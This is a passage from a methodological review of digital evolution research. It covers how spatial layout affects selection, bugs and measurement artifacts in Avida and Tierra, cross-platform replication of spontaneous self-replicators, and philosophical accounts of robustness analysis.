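Some results hold in every layout researchers have tried. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues found that self-replicators emerged from random code in all their setups, including a grid of 32,400 programs that could each interact only with programs up to two cells away. Placing offspring near their parents also slows the spread of a beneficial mutation in Avida-like grids, in abstract models and, according to *A new study highlights the need for considering spatial structure* (Genes to Genomes), in simulations of sexual populations.

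The effect on diversity is less consistent. Moreno and colleagues found that lineages were further apart on Avida's grid, but Jha and colleagues found that programs differed more from each other in well-mixed populations. This may be partly because Jha and colleagues compared only the programs' code, which can stay similar even in lineages that have long been separate. The programs in their study also overwrite parts of one another, so random pairing can mix pieces of code from the whole population.

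On less regular graphs, the result can depend on the order of birth and death. In a star graph, one central cell is linked to all the others, which have no other links. According to *Impact of complex spatial population structure on early and long-term adaptation* (2024), the star strengthens selection if an organism reproduces first, with fitter ones doing so more often, and its offspring then replaces a neighbor, much as in Avida. If instead a random organism dies first and its neighbors compete to fill the gap, the star weakens selection, because whenever an outer organism dies, the central one reproduces into the gap however unfit it is. Abbara, Pagani and colleagues (2024), in *Mutant fate in spatially structured populations on graphs*, put a whole subpopulation at each point of the star, as in laboratory experiments. In their model, the star weakens selection when migration is stronger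 in one direction than in the other.

A population can become fitter in the long run even if its layout weakens selection for beneficial mutants. *Long-term evolutionary dynamics on graphs* describes a graph on which beneficial mutants take over less often than in a well-mixed population, but which keeps out harmful mutants so much better that its population ends up fitter. An experiment that follows a single beneficial mutation would therefore rank these two layouts in the wrong order for a long run, in which harmful mutations also keep arriving.

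## Ruling out bugs and artifacts of measurement

Changing a platform's rules one at a time is informative only if the software follows those rules and the measurements capture what the researcher intends to measure. Otherwise the result may be an artifact, a product of the software or the measuring procedure mistaken for a finding about evolution.

### Errors, loopholes and unplanned features

Lehman and colleagues describe how Robert Feldt, in 1997, tried to evolve control software for braking aircraft that land on a carrier. Nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers, which made Feldt suspicious. He found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he examined the physics simulator. The evolved controllers produced a force too large for the computer to store, and the number rolled over to zero, so the simulator scored a violent landing as a perfectly gentle one.

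A loophole exists when the software works as written but the reward or measurement doesn't match the researcher's aim. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved small neural networks that had to learn during their lifetimes which objects were food and which were poison. The researchers noticed that some of the best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their input. Food and poison had always alternated, so a network could score well by reversing whatever had last earned a reward. The researchers closed the loophole by presenting the objects in random order.

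An unplanned feature of the virtual world can also produce surprising but valid results. Babak Hodjat's system evolved solutions to a signal-routing problem, but the solutions seemed to have too few rules. Hodjat's team expected to find a bug, but the solutions passed a test of every possible case. They relied on the order in which the software evaluated rules, which was part of how that world worked.

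Researchers can also dismiss a real result as an artifact. In an experiment on Aevol, individuals evolved to secrete a substance that helped their neighbors, and the researchers then raised the fitness penalty for secreting it. Most populations soon lost the genes for secretion, but some consistently kept them in repeated runs. In those populations, the genes often overlapped with essential ones, so a mutation that stopped secretion would usually have broken an essential gene too. The student who discovered this, Antoine Frénoy, thought it was an uninteresting quirk of Aevol until colleagues told him that genes overlap in nature too.

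If researchers find a coding error, they need to fix it and repeat the runs. If they find a loophole, they need a better measurement or a narrower claim. An unplanned feature can stay, but it becomes another rule that the result may depend on. Whether such a feature counts as an artifact can depend on the question. Avida's accidental genome duplication is a legitimate part of how genomes grow in Avida, but it would be an artifact in a study of how often genomes double in general.

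### Rewards for unsorted lists

Bryson and Ofria's sorting environment gives an organism ten random numbers and rewards it for outputting them in descending order. A partly sorted list earns less, depending on how many more moves it would take to sort it fully. Bryson and Ofria set the rewards so that an organism that didn't sort would gain nothing on average.

Avida's default input-output instruction outputs the number in a register and replaces it with the next input. An organism that executes this instruction repeatedly echoes its inputs in their original order. A single mutation that inserts the instruction into the copy loop may be enough to cause this, because the loop already repeats. Ten random numbers are sometimes partly in order by chance, so an organism that echoes them can earn a reward without sorting anything.

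When Bryson and Ofria split the combined input/output instruction into separate input and output instructions, median task success in the sorting environment fell from 0.00016 to zero and stayed there through all their later changes. After the split, echoing inputs required two coordinated mutations and twice as many executed instructions. Real sorting should have become easier, if anything, because organisms had finer control over their data, and the split improved results in four other environments. Bryson and Ofria concluded that the drop was probably an artifact of the sorting environment.

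They call echoing the most likely explanation but did not test it directly. A rough calculation supports it. If the score halves for every swap of neighboring numbers still needed to sort the list, a list in random order would earn about 0.00008 of the maximum on average. Before the split, the median scores under the various instruction sets ranged from about 0.0001 to 0.00025, low enough for echoing to explain. A direct test would give evolved organisms lists in ascending order. An organism that sorts would still output a descending list, while one that echoes would score almost nothing.

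The artifact could also explain smaller differences. Letting several no-operation instructions modify one instruction had raised median success at sorting from 0.000131 to 0.000155. With 200 populations per instruction set, this gain was statistically significant, but if the organisms were echoing, it did not reflect any ability to sort. A significant difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but an artifact can produce one as reliably as a real ability can.

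Sorting is possible in Avida, despite the median of zero. A hand-written organism can do it with the default instruction set, although it fills nearly every place in both of its stacks. After Bryson and Ofria added conditional instructions, a few populations reached nearly 0.7 percent of the maximum. That is about 40 times the median before the split, so these populations may have begun to sort.

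### A test that selected for not replicating

Another case from Lehman and colleagues' collection happened in Avida. Ofria wanted to study how organisms evolve robustness to mutations, so he tried to stop them from also evolving to replicate faster. He had Avida pause at every mutation, run the mutant alone in a test environment, and remove it if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed constant at first but later started to rise despite this procedure.

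Because the test environment always supplied the same input numbers, organisms evolved that stopped replicating when they received those numbers. In the main population, where the inputs were different, they replicated faster than their ancestors.

Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as those in the main population. This helped, but replication rates still rose because organisms evolved to perform rewarded tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50 percent chance of passing the test and could then benefit from the task in the main population. Ofria solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage during the run and removing any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

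Ofria noticed the problem because replication rates rose when he expected them to stay constant. Feldt's solutions were suspiciously good, and the networks that ignored their input were suspiciously simple. Researchers are much less likely to look for an artifact when it produces the result they expected.

### Errors and corrections in published work

Bugs affected Avida early on. In *Digital Evolution*, O'Neill (2003) quotes Adami recalling that the team would leave the system running overnight and find "weird things" the next morning, because a bug had led evolution down a strange path. Adami says that getting to know the system well enough was the hard part of the next five years.

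The clearest case of an artifact in a published Avida result comes from *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms* (Comas, Moya and González-Candelas, 2005), which repeated a 2001 experiment by Claus Wilke and colleagues. Wilke's team had evolved pairs of organisms from common ancestors, one at a low mutation rate and one at a high rate, and then made them compete. The faster replicator won at low mutation rates, but above a critical rate the slower one won because mutations harmed it less.

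Avida gave every organism in a competition a random starting priority so that the system wouldn't collapse when they all tried to use the processor at once. The original study had used the same list of priorities in every competition between a given pair. Comas and his coauthors first repeated the competitions with the original lists, and the critical rates matched in nine of the 12 pairs. They then drew a new list for each competition, and the average critical rate rose from 1.39 to 2.05 mutations per genome.

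With new lists, the critical rate rose in eight pairs but fell from 3.5 to 0.5 in one, and another pair no longer showed a clear pattern. The fixed lists had also made the results look more uniform than they were. The critical rate was the same at every population size tested, from 250 to 3,600, in 11 of the 12 pairs with fixed lists but in only three with new ones.

Comas and colleagues still found that slower but more robust organisms could win at high mutation rates, so Wilke and colleagues' main conclusion held. The exact threshold matters more to anyone applying the result to RNA viruses, which usually have about one mutation per genome or fewer. The problem was that the competitions shared a starting condition that should have varied. The software itself worked as intended.

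A coding error affected a well-known evolutionary simulation outside Avida and Tierra, in which laboratories with different research habits compete and produce "child" laboratories. Smaldino and McElreath (2023) explain in *Correction to* "The natural selection of bad science" that their 2016 program always used the initial rate at which laboratories repeated earlier studies, instead of each laboratory's own rate. A laboratory's own rate could mutate but had no effect on its success, so selection could not act on it.

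*Replication of the natural selection of bad science* reports that a second team rebuilt the model and reproduced most of the original graphs, but not the one in which this rate evolved. In the rebuilt model, the rate at first climbed to nearly 100 percent. Smaldino and McElreath say that their paper's conclusions are unaffected. Setting the rate by hand, once high and once low, and comparing the laboratories' success would have exposed the error without a second model.

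Formal corrections of Avida results due to bugs are hard to find, and it is unclear whether bugs altered any published result from Tierra. This is only weak evidence that the software was sound, because researchers usually fix such problems and then report only the final, successful experiments, as Lehman and colleagues point out.

Bugs can also make evolution look less successful. After Moriarty and Miikkulainen changed the simulator for a robot arm, evolving controllers for the arm took five times as long. The change had disabled the arm's main motor. The controllers still reached their targets by whipping the elbow around so that its momentum turned the whole robot, so the fault would not have shown up in a record of successes alone.

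### Checks and their costs

Lenski and his coauthors disabled one instruction at a time in an organism that performed EQU. This test shows which instructions an organism needs to earn the reward, and it takes only as many runs as the genome has instructions. In the sorting environment, an organism that sorted would need instructions for comparing and storing numbers, while one that only echoed its input would need little beyond the input-output instruction and its copy loop.

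This method can miss code that has a backup, because disabling either copy alone changes nothing. Testing pairs of changes can find such code but requires far more tests. A genome of 100 instructions drawn from a set of 26 has 2,500 possible single substitutions and about 3.1 million double ones. Bryson built a tool that tests all single and double mutations of a genotype, including insertions and deletions, and used it on genotypes along evolved lineages.

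Running an organism alone shows whether it can replicate without help. According to Avida's *Settings for genealogy info in the test cpu* (2014), doing this for every organism isn't worth the time, and in some ecosystem experiments it is impossible. For some statistics, Avida therefore counts only genotypes that have had more than a chosen number of organisms, since these are probably alive. Testing an organism alone can also be misleading, because a Tierra parasite would appear sterile without a host, and Ofria's experiment shows that the test inputs can change the result.

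A control without rewards shows how often a task appears when selection doesn't favor it. *The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms*, which criticizes some of Avida's usual settings as "un-biological", describes experiments without merit bonuses, run to find out which logic operations arise by mutation alone. If a task were just as common without its reward as with it, the reward couldn't explain why it evolved. The control needs its own replicates, so it can double the number of runs in an experiment.

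Researchers can switch off mutation to look for unintended sources of variation. Ray's Tierra populations kept evolving with mutation off because parasites scrambled genomes. In Avida, the same control could reveal organisms that produce altered offspring by copying themselves incorrectly.

Running the experiment on another version of the software can expose an error that programmers introduced or fixed between versions, but not one that both versions share. Bryson states that the default virtual processor works the same way in all versions of Avida 2 up to 2.13, although some details in the configuration files changed. If two of these versions give different results, their settings may be the cause, and copying the old settings into the new version is an easy first check.

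Publishing the code and settings takes little work and lets outsiders run the other checks. Bryson and Ofria released their configuration files, analysis scripts and results, so anyone who doubts the echo explanation can use them to repeat the runs. The settings have to include details that seem unimportant, such as starting priorities. Comas and colleagues could attribute the higher critical rates to the priorities only because they had first repeated the experiment with the original lists.

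## Repeating a result on other platforms and in living organisms

Repeating an experiment on another version of Avida can expose a programming error, but all versions share most of their rules. To find out whether a result depends on those rules, researchers have to repeat the experiment on a different platform or in living organisms. The results will never agree in every detail, so researchers also have to decide how much agreement is enough.

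### Three standards of agreement

Researchers who simulate societies faced this problem early. In *Aligning Simulation Models*, Axtell, Axelrod and colleagues (1996) used a different model, Sugarscape, to try to reproduce Axelrod's model of how culture spreads, and distinguished three standards of equivalence. Numerical identity means both models give the same numbers. Distributional equivalence means results vary from run to run in the same way, so the models can't be distinguished by a statistical test. Relational equivalence means only that the same change has the same kind of effect in both models, such as shorter genomes when the mutation rate is raised.

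The same settings and random seed should reproduce a run exactly within one platform, so checking for identical numbers is a useful test there. The test makes no sense between Tierra and Avida, because a random number that flips a bit in one might determine where a new organism goes in the other.

Distributional equivalence is usually too strict a test for comparing platforms. Even within Avida, studies that used the same standard rewards differed by more than chance in how often EQU evolved. Platforms can also easily pass the test by accident, because an experiment with ten runs on each would detect only the largest differences.

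That leaves relational equivalence as the reasonable standard for comparing platforms. Avida and Aevol meet this standard for the effect of mutation rates on genome length. Two platforms can agree on the direction of a single effect by chance, since it can only go up or down, so comparing how several settings rank on each platform is a better test.

A replication can fail even this standard for reasons unrelated to the theory. One researcher rebuilt James March's model of learning in organizations from its published description, but the results didn't consistently show the original patterns until a member of an earlier replication team shared his notes.

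### Self-replicators from random code

Most digital evolution experiments start from a hand-written ancestor. *Computational Life* tested in several programming languages whether self-replicators also arise without one. Its main language was BFF, a variant of the minimal language Brainfuck in which programs can rewrite their own code. Each program starts as 64 random bytes. The software picks two programs, joins them end to end, executes the result and cuts it in half. The software doesn't reward copying, but a program that writes itself over its partner becomes more common.

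Replicators took over in 40 percent of 1,000 BFF runs within 16,000 epochs, or rounds in which each program interacts about once. In Forth, a language built around a stack, they took over in almost all runs within 1,000 epochs. They also arose in the machine code of two real processors, the Z80 and the 8080. These last two results are not fully independent, because the Z80 extends the 8080 and runs nearly all of its code.

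Replicators never arose in SUBLEQ, a language whose only instruction subtracts one number from another and jumps if the result isn't positive. Self-replication is possible in SUBLEQ, but a program has to copy itself using subtraction, so even the shortest replicator is probably long and therefore unlikely to arise by chance. Replicators may have failed to appear only because they are rare, as they turned out to be among random programs in Avida.

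The results from these languages are far from distributionally equivalent, but they do support the claim that replicators can arise from random code in quite different languages. As SUBLEQ shows, replicators may not readily appear even in a language where replication is possible.

### What the interactions contribute

*Computational Life* attributed the replicators to programs interacting and modifying themselves. In July 2026, Knierim, Versari and colleagues, including some of the same researchers, reconsidered this in *BFF*. The original study had recognized replicators when they took over the population, or "soup", and made its contents much easier to compress. *BFF* instead tested individual programs. Its detector runs a program beside random partners for five generations, repeats this with fresh partners, and counts how many of the program's 64 bytes reliably survive. A program that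 scores at least 48 counts as a replicator.

With this detector, the first replicator appeared after an average of 2.5 million interactions. In a soup of about 131,000 programs, the size used in the original BFF experiments, that would take about 40 epochs. The comparison is rough because the two studies' main versions of BFF differ, but it suggests that many replicators appear early and die out without taking over.

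Knierim and colleagues then compared interaction against generating programs at random. They counted each interaction as two programs tested, because it changes up to two programs.

| Source of programs | Programs tested per replicator found |
|---|---|
| Interaction in BFF | 5 million |
| Random bytes, all equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes, in the proportions BFF writes shortly before a takeover | 1.7 million |
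| Random bytes, half of them commands | 450,000 |
| The same, with the number 64 added to the commands | 94,000 |

The number 64 helps because it can place a program's reading and writing positions exactly one program length apart, ready to copy. With this last mix, random sampling needs about 53 times fewer programs than interaction does. (The paper says roughly 25, which doesn't match its own counts.)

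Sampling whole new programs changes far more bytes than an interaction, which alters only 1 or 2 percent of them before a takeover. For a fairer comparison, Knierim and colleagues mutated existing programs at similar rates. At 1 percent per byte, finding a replicator took 440 million programs when all bytes were equally likely, 19 million with the mix that BFF arrived at by itself, and just under 1 million with the mix that included 64. So at realistic rates, mutation beats interaction only if someone supplies a good mix of bytes. The result weakens the claim that interaction is an especially powerful way to search, but interaction still did better than mutation that used BFF's own mix.

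The researchers also tested whether replicators form by combining smaller pieces. They canceled interactions that joined pieces of code with too long a history of earlier joins, or with too many different sources. Replicators still appeared, somewhat more slowly under the tightest limits, but no longer took over the soup. Even when the researchers canceled every interaction that copied anything, so that programs could change bytes only by adding or subtracting one, 40 percent of runs had produced a replicator after 50 million epochs.

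This separates two claims that the original experiments had combined. Random change alone can produce a replicator, at a rate that depends heavily on the mix of bytes. The replicator must then interact with other programs to spread, because a program can multiply only by writing over others.

### Pargellis's Amoeba

Amoeba, an older platform from a different research group, allows a comparison. Andrew Pargellis of Bell Laboratories built it in the mid-1990s. It resembles Tierra but starts from random code. Its memory had 1,000 slots, according to a *New Scientist* article quoted in Tyler's *Modelling of abiogenesis* (1996). Pargellis filled 700 of them with random sequences of 1 to 25 instructions, and a reaper kept making room for new sequences.

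Pargellis cut Tierra's instruction set to 16, and about one in 100,000 random sequences of five instructions could replicate. There are 16^5, or about a million, such sequences, so around ten of them were replicators. In a later version with 32 instructions, about one in 20 million random sequences could replicate.

That is close to the one in 29 million for BFF with equally likely bytes, and to the one in 17 million for random 15-instruction genomes in Avida. But the match means little, because a different mix of bytes changes BFF's figure to one in 94,000, and Amoeba's figure changed 200-fold with the instruction set. None of these numbers should be taken as the chance that life starts in a computer.

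The designer of the larger version of Amoeba chose its 32 instructions so that a replicator would need nine essential ones, but *Spontaneous Generation and Colony Formation in the Amoeba World* (2000) reports colonies whose members had only seven. Members shared processors with their neighbors, so they didn't need code to keep control of their own. If only one of the 32 instructions works in each essential place, needing two fewer makes a replicator about 1,000 times more likely to assemble by chance.

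These colonies typically had about 200 replicating members. Like Tierra's social organisms, they saved code by letting execution run from one genome into the next. Both results depend on a memory in which processors can cross from one organism to another, so neither could appear in default Avida.

*Self-Replicators Emerge from a Self-Organizing Prebiotic Computer World* (Greenbaum and Pargellis, 2017) describes a later version of Amoeba with template-like addressing and a steady supply of fresh randomness. Replicators still arose, although researchers had expected these changes to make them very unlikely. The mix of instructions first became uneven, then short pieces of code spread through memory, and finally some of these pieces combined into replicators.

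Results from BFF are consistent with the first of these steps. Random sequences drawn from the byte mix that BFF writes before a takeover are 17 times as likely to be replicators as sequences drawn from equally likely bytes, although early replicators may already have influenced that mix. The platforms seem to differ on the last step, since replicators still appeared in BFF when combinations were limited. A similar blocking experiment in Amoeba would show whether combining pieces is necessary for replicators to appear there or is just how they usually do.

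Amoeba and BFF also weaken the lesson from Coreworld that self-replicators need write protection. Greenbaum and Pargellis used no write protection in Amoeba, and BFF doesn't protect paired programs from each other. A BFF program can damage only one partner at a time, though, which probably limits the harm.

### Blocking the easy way to copy

The same Google group has repeated the Z80 result in a new setup. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) started with about 524,000 random programs of 32 bytes, half the length of a BFF program. They divided the programs among 32 grids and assigned each grid a polynomial. A program that calculated its polynomial correctly was always selected for an interaction, while one that failed had a 30 percent chance of being selected. A program still had to copy itself to leave descendants.

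Replicators arose consistently and in the same order. The early ones used pairs of instructions that each copied two bytes, so copying filled the whole program. Later ones used LDIR, a Z80 instruction that copies a block of memory at once. They needed only a few bytes for copying and could use the rest for calculation. LDIR replicators still took over, though more slowly, when the researchers removed the advantage for solving polynomials.

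This result might depend on the Z80's ready-made copying instruction, LDIR, so Cicala and colleagues removed it and two related instructions. The shift from sprawling to compact replicators still occurred, but with a different compact replicator, which used an instruction that copies one byte at a time inside a loop. It spread much more slowly, and without the advantage for solving polynomials, it hadn't finished replacing the early type after ten million epochs.

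Researchers have seen spontaneous replicators in other systems too. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) mentions John Koza's experiments, in which random search also found self-replicating Lisp programs. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) draws a parallel with Nils Barricelli's much older work, in which self-replicating patterns arose from simple local rules in a one-dimensional automaton.

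But in program-based systems, the virtual machine supplies most of the machinery for building a copy. A BFF replicator only has to copy its bytes, because the machine can already execute them in their new location. In the self-reproducing cellular automata of John von Neumann and Christopher Langton, the replicator itself has to contain the machinery that builds the next one. Agreement among BFF, Forth and Z80 code is therefore weak evidence that a result would hold in systems where replicators must build that machinery themselves.

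### High mutation rates and robust types

Claus Wilke and colleagues found that slower but more robust Avida organisms can win at high mutation rates, an effect known as "survival of the flattest". Researchers have replicated it more fully than any other Avida finding discussed here, repeating it both in Avida and in living systems.

How closely the Avida replication by Comas and colleagues matched the original result depended on the starting priorities. Most of the critical mutation rates matched when the replication used the original priorities, which is close to numerical agreement. When each competition had new priorities, only the direction of the effect held, and only in most pairs of organisms.

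Francisco Codoñer and colleagues tested the idea in 2006 with viroids, small infectious RNA molecules that make no proteins. They infected chrysanthemums with two viroid species, a fast-growing one whose population was genetically uniform and a slow-growing one with much more variation. When ultraviolet light raised the mutation rate, the slower species gained the advantage. However, because they were separate species, they differed in more than speed and robustness.

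Rafael Sanjuán and colleagues came closer to the original design in 2007 by using two populations of vesicular stomatitis virus, one that replicated faster and one that tolerated mutations better. The faster population won under ordinary conditions, but the more tolerant one won when the researchers added chemicals that cause mutations.

In *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration*, Canino-Koning, Wiser and Ofria (2019) also cite laboratory work with phage, viruses that infect bacteria, as extending the Avida result. They point out that such experiments can't match Avida's precision because, in living organisms, researchers can usually measure the mutation rate only afterward, or raise it crudely with chemicals or radiation. The biological tests therefore replicate the direction of the effect but not the critical rate.

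LDIR replicators in the Z80 soup tolerated mutations better than the type they replaced. But Cicala and colleagues didn't compare mutation rates in that experiment, so it can't show whether this is another case of a higher rate changing which type wins.

### Measuring half and doubling

Sometimes the same unexpected trick evolves on two platforms. In both Tierra and Avida, some organisms evolved to find their length by measuring half of themselves and doubling the result.

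In one Tierra run, Ray found organisms that had lost the template marking their end. They subtracted the address of their beginning from the address of a template in the middle of the genome to get half their length, then doubled it by shifting the binary number one place to the left. If the beginning were at address 1,000 and the middle template at 1,030, the organism would get a half-length of 30 and a full length of 60.

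This trick gives the right length, unlike the doubling that earned another Tierra organism CPU time for empty memory. It also takes less code, because the ancestor's end template takes up four instructions while the shift needs only one, and the middle template may already have been there for another purpose.

In Avida, this shortcut locked the genome length of many populations, using the copy loop instead of the middle template. Ofria and colleagues don't give separate counts for the populations that doubled and those that used other shortcuts, and Ray mentions the trick in one run without saying how many runs he checked for it. We therefore can't compare how often it appeared on the two platforms.

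The conditions for the trick are very similar on both platforms. The ancestor finds its own ends, calculates its length and uses that length to request memory. Both platforms use complementary templates, although Avida's three no-operation instructions match in a circle, with A matching B, B matching C and C matching A.

The designers also supplied the means of doubling. Ray left numbers out of Tierra's instructions, so programs have to build them by flipping the lowest bit and shifting left. Shifting left doubles a number, so Tierra's language had a doubling instruction from the start. Avida has one too.

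In Avida, direct matching delayed the loss of flexible measurement, which suggests that complementary templates encourage the doubling trick. Nobody seems to have tried direct matching in Tierra. If complementary templates have the same effect there, the trick should appear later or less often in runs with direct matching. This would be an easy test of relational equivalence, since only the way the platform matches templates has to change.

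### Physis and the shortage of direct replications

Few experiments have been designed to repeat one platform's result on another. The match between Tierra and Avida on doubling is known because researchers on each platform happened to describe doubling. Direct replication takes a lot of work because the experimenter has to write a new ancestor and find comparable settings for rewards, mutation and death.

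Physis was meant to make this easier. Egri-Nagy and Nehaniv explain in *Evolvability of the Genotype-Phenotype Relation in Populations of Self-Replicating Digital Organisms* that one of the original goals of Physis was to run the processor designs of Tierra, Avida and a third platform, Primordial Soup, in the same software with the same measurements. They then set this goal aside for a more ambitious one, letting the processor itself evolve.

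In Physis, the first part of each genome describes the processor on which the rest will run. For instance, the letters RRSSSBSS specify two registers, a stack with three places and a stack with two. The next part defines the organism's instructions, each built from simpler ones. An organism first builds this processor and then executes the remaining code on it. Because organisms copy the description along with the rest of the genome, mutations can change the processor too.

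Egri-Nagy and Nehaniv wrote two ancestors that used the same method of replication on different processors, one with four registers and the other with two registers and a small stack. They did five runs on each processor, with faster replication as the only advantage. The four-register organisms went from 857 cycles per offspring to an average of 414 for offspring after the first, and the others went from 1,369 to 662. Evolved organisms on both processors needed 48 percent of their ancestor's time, so the proportional improvement did not depend on the processor, although with five runs each, a difference of several percentage points could have gone unnoticed.

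The Physis ancestors measured their length by counting instructions in a loop. Evolution replaced this loop in every run, but never by doubling. Some organisms began executing the part of the genome that describes the processor, so they obtained their size sooner. Others used an instruction that subtracts one and wraps around at the end of the genome. Starting from zero, this instruction jumps to the last position and so gives the length almost immediately.

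Avida organisms evolved a similar shortcut when their instruction set included a command that returns genome length. The doubling trick thus looks like one case of a broader pattern, in which organisms that must measure themselves evolve ways to do it with less computation. Which method evolves depends on the instructions available and on how the ancestor measured itself.

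## Deciding what agreement across platforms shows

When two platforms produce the same result, the result may be general, or the platforms may share whatever caused it. The doubling trick in Tierra and Avida is hard to interpret because both platforms gave their organisms templates and a way to double numbers. Biologists and philosophers have debated since the 1960s when agreement among simplified models counts as evidence. They use the term robustness analysis for changing a model's assumptions or platform to see which results persist. This sense of robustness is unrelated to organisms' tolerance of mutations.

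### Truth from false models

In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Levins (1966) argued that no population model can be as general, realistic and precise as biologists would like, so every workable model contains false simplifications. He proposed studying the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If they all led to similar results, he called the result a "robust theorem", and he took truth to lie in what the models agree on despite their different simplifications.

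One of Levins's examples is the theorem that species in an uncertain environment evolve to live in a broad range of conditions. His first model had only two environments and fixed how quickly fitness falls as conditions depart from an organism's optimum. His second had a continuous range of environments and allowed fitness to fall in any pattern. Both models led to the theorem, but both calculated the best possible population and left out genetics. Levins therefore added a third model, with one gene in two versions, to check that the agreement didn't come from leaving out genetics.

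He also gave an example of agreement that misleads. Two quite different models imply that populations with a high growth rate, r, are smaller on average. In both, a high r also makes an overcrowded population crash faster, which nobody had intended when defining r. The result reverses if outside predators remove a constant fraction p of the population in the simpler model:

dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K − px,

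where x is the size of the population and K is the number the environment can support. The population now settles at K(1 − p/r). With K = 1,000 and p = 0.1, that is 500 when r is 0.2 and 800 when r is 0.5, so faster growth now produces a larger population.

### An objection and a reply

Orzack and Sober (1993) objected in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building* that comparing models involves no data about the world. If modelers know that at least one of their models is true, a result that all the models share must be true. If they know that all the models are false, or don't know whether any is true, agreement may reflect "something common among the frameworks and not something about the world" (quoted in Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen 2023, *Robustness analysis*).

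This objection applies to digital evolution. Every platform is false as a model of bacteria, since bacteria do not find their genes by searching for no-operation instructions. If Orzack and Sober are right, even perfect agreement among platforms would not by itself be evidence about bacteria.

Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, replied that the analysis doesn't confirm the shared result. Instead, it finds a conditional statement that researchers can then apply to the world. It has four steps:

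1. Find a result that a varied group of models share.
2. Find the common structure that produces the result in each model.
3. Translate this mathematical link into a claim about real systems.
4. Find out which conditions break the link.

Weisberg's example concerns a pesticide that kills both predators and prey. In the simplest model, the average number of predators divided by the average number of prey is rb/m, where r is the growth rate of the prey, b is the rate at which predators turn captured prey into offspring, and m is the death rate of the predators. The pesticide lowers r and raises m, so the ratio falls, leaving relatively more prey. If r drops from 1 to 0.8 and m rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the ratio falls by 43 percent. The simplest model also predicts that both populations oscillate forever. When the model includes a limit on the number of prey, they no longer do, but the pesticide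 still leaves relatively more prey.

The common structure is that the growth rate of the prey mostly controls the number of predators, while the death rate of the predators mostly controls the number of prey. The robust theorem is that if a system has this structure and nothing else interferes, a general pesticide will favor the prey. Before using the theorem to predict what will happen in a particular field, an ecologist needs reason to think the field has this structure.

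Tierra's parasites fit the same scheme. The common structure is shared copying machinery and an advantage for short genomes, and the result is parasitism. Applying the theorem to early RNA molecules requires chemical evidence about whether they could copy one another. Finding parasites on more platforms would strengthen the theorem but couldn't provide that evidence.

### How varied the platforms have to be

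Houkes and colleagues distinguish between changing the value of a model's parameter, an assumption about how the system works, and the whole framework that represents the system. Running Avida at a new mutation rate changes a parameter, and replacing its infection rule changes an assumption. Going from Tierra to Avida changes many assumptions but little of the framework, because both represent an organism as a machine-code program that copies itself. Aevol's framework differs more, since its individuals don't copy themselves.

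Agreement across frameworks is harder to obtain and probably worth more. Houkes and colleagues suggest that changing the framework may be most useful when a result fails to carry over, because the failure can expose an assumption that everyone had overlooked. The short parasites that evolved in Tierra did not appear in Cosmos, for example, but the two platforms differed in too many ways to isolate the cause.

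Weisberg suggests that if a sufficiently varied set of models share a structure, the real system very likely has it too. In *Robust!*, Houkes and Vaesen argue that this inference depends on how researchers choose the set. They discuss simulations of competing technologies in which, under strong competition, technologies disappeared at least as fast as new ones arrived. The result held over a range of parameter values, but every model assumed that competition drives the spread of technology. Other models explain the same sales figures by word of mouth or by old products wearing out. Agreement among the competition models therefore can't show that competition is the cause.

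Agreement across a narrow set of models adds little to what researchers already believed about the set as a whole. But a very wide set may include models that nobody finds credible, and failing to reproduce the result in one of those wouldn't count against it. So in digital evolution, 20 platforms with self-copying programs can show which rules matter to someone who already accepts that such programs can represent bacterial genomes, but they shouldn't reassure someone who doubts it.

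A newer objection is that running a model can't provide evidence, because its result follows from its assumptions. McLoone, Orzack and Sober argued in 2025 that accounts of robustness treat such logical truths as if they were new information. Lehtinen, in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, answers that real modelers don't know in advance everything that follows from their assumptions. Deriving a result without a suspect assumption should make them more confident that the remaining core assumptions produce it.

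Lehtinen's answer suits digital evolution well because researchers usually have to run a program to find out what happens, even though the program, the settings and the random seed determine the outcome. Lehtinen also accepts two limits. The gain is negligible if everyone already expected the changed assumption to be irrelevant, so repeating an Avida experiment with a different random number generator adds little. It also concerns only the link between the core and the result, so evidence about the world still has to come from outside the models.

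### Counting independent platforms

*Derivational Robustness and Independence* points out that even a result that persists through many changes can come from a false assumption that all the models share. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a result appears on a platform with a probability of 0.9 if it is general and 0.3 if it isn't. Seeing it on one platform multiplies the odds that it is general by 0.9/0.3, or 3. Seeing it on three independent platforms multiplies the odds by 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. But if the three platforms share the design feature that decides the outcome, the second and third are bound to repeat the first, so all three together multiply the odds by only 3.

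Someone who initially gave the result a 20 percent chance of being general would raise that to 87 percent if three independent platforms agreed. If the three platforms shared the feature, the chance would rise only to 43 percent, and the result would still more likely be specific to the design.

Researchers seldom know whether their platforms share the deciding feature. The table shows how much agreement among three platforms is worth when they might.

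| Chance that the platforms share the deciding feature | Factor by which agreement multiplies the odds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 27 |
| 10% | 14 |
| 50% | 5 |
| 100% | 3 |

A 10 percent chance that a shared feature caused the agreement halves its value as evidence. If there is a 10 percent chance that all the platforms share the feature, the evidential factor stays below 20 however many platforms are added, compared with 243 for five independent platforms.

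With these numbers, a failure to replicate is more informative than a success. A platform would fail to show the result with probability 0.1 if the result were general and 0.7 if it weren't, so one failure divides the odds that it is general by 7, and outweighing that takes two independent successes. This assumes the replication was sound, since a poorly written ancestor could also make a general result disappear.

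Testing a result on a platform that lacks the suspected feature is therefore better than testing it on more platforms that share it. If a result that isn't general would appear on such a platform only 5 percent of the time, a single success multiplies the odds that the result is general by 18. The philosopher Jonah Schupbach bases an account of robustness on eliminating rival explanations in this way. His example is the jittery motion of pollen grains in water, which some people attributed to a sexual drive in the pollen. Seeing the same motion in inorganic particles ruled that out, whereas testing more kinds of pollen would not have.

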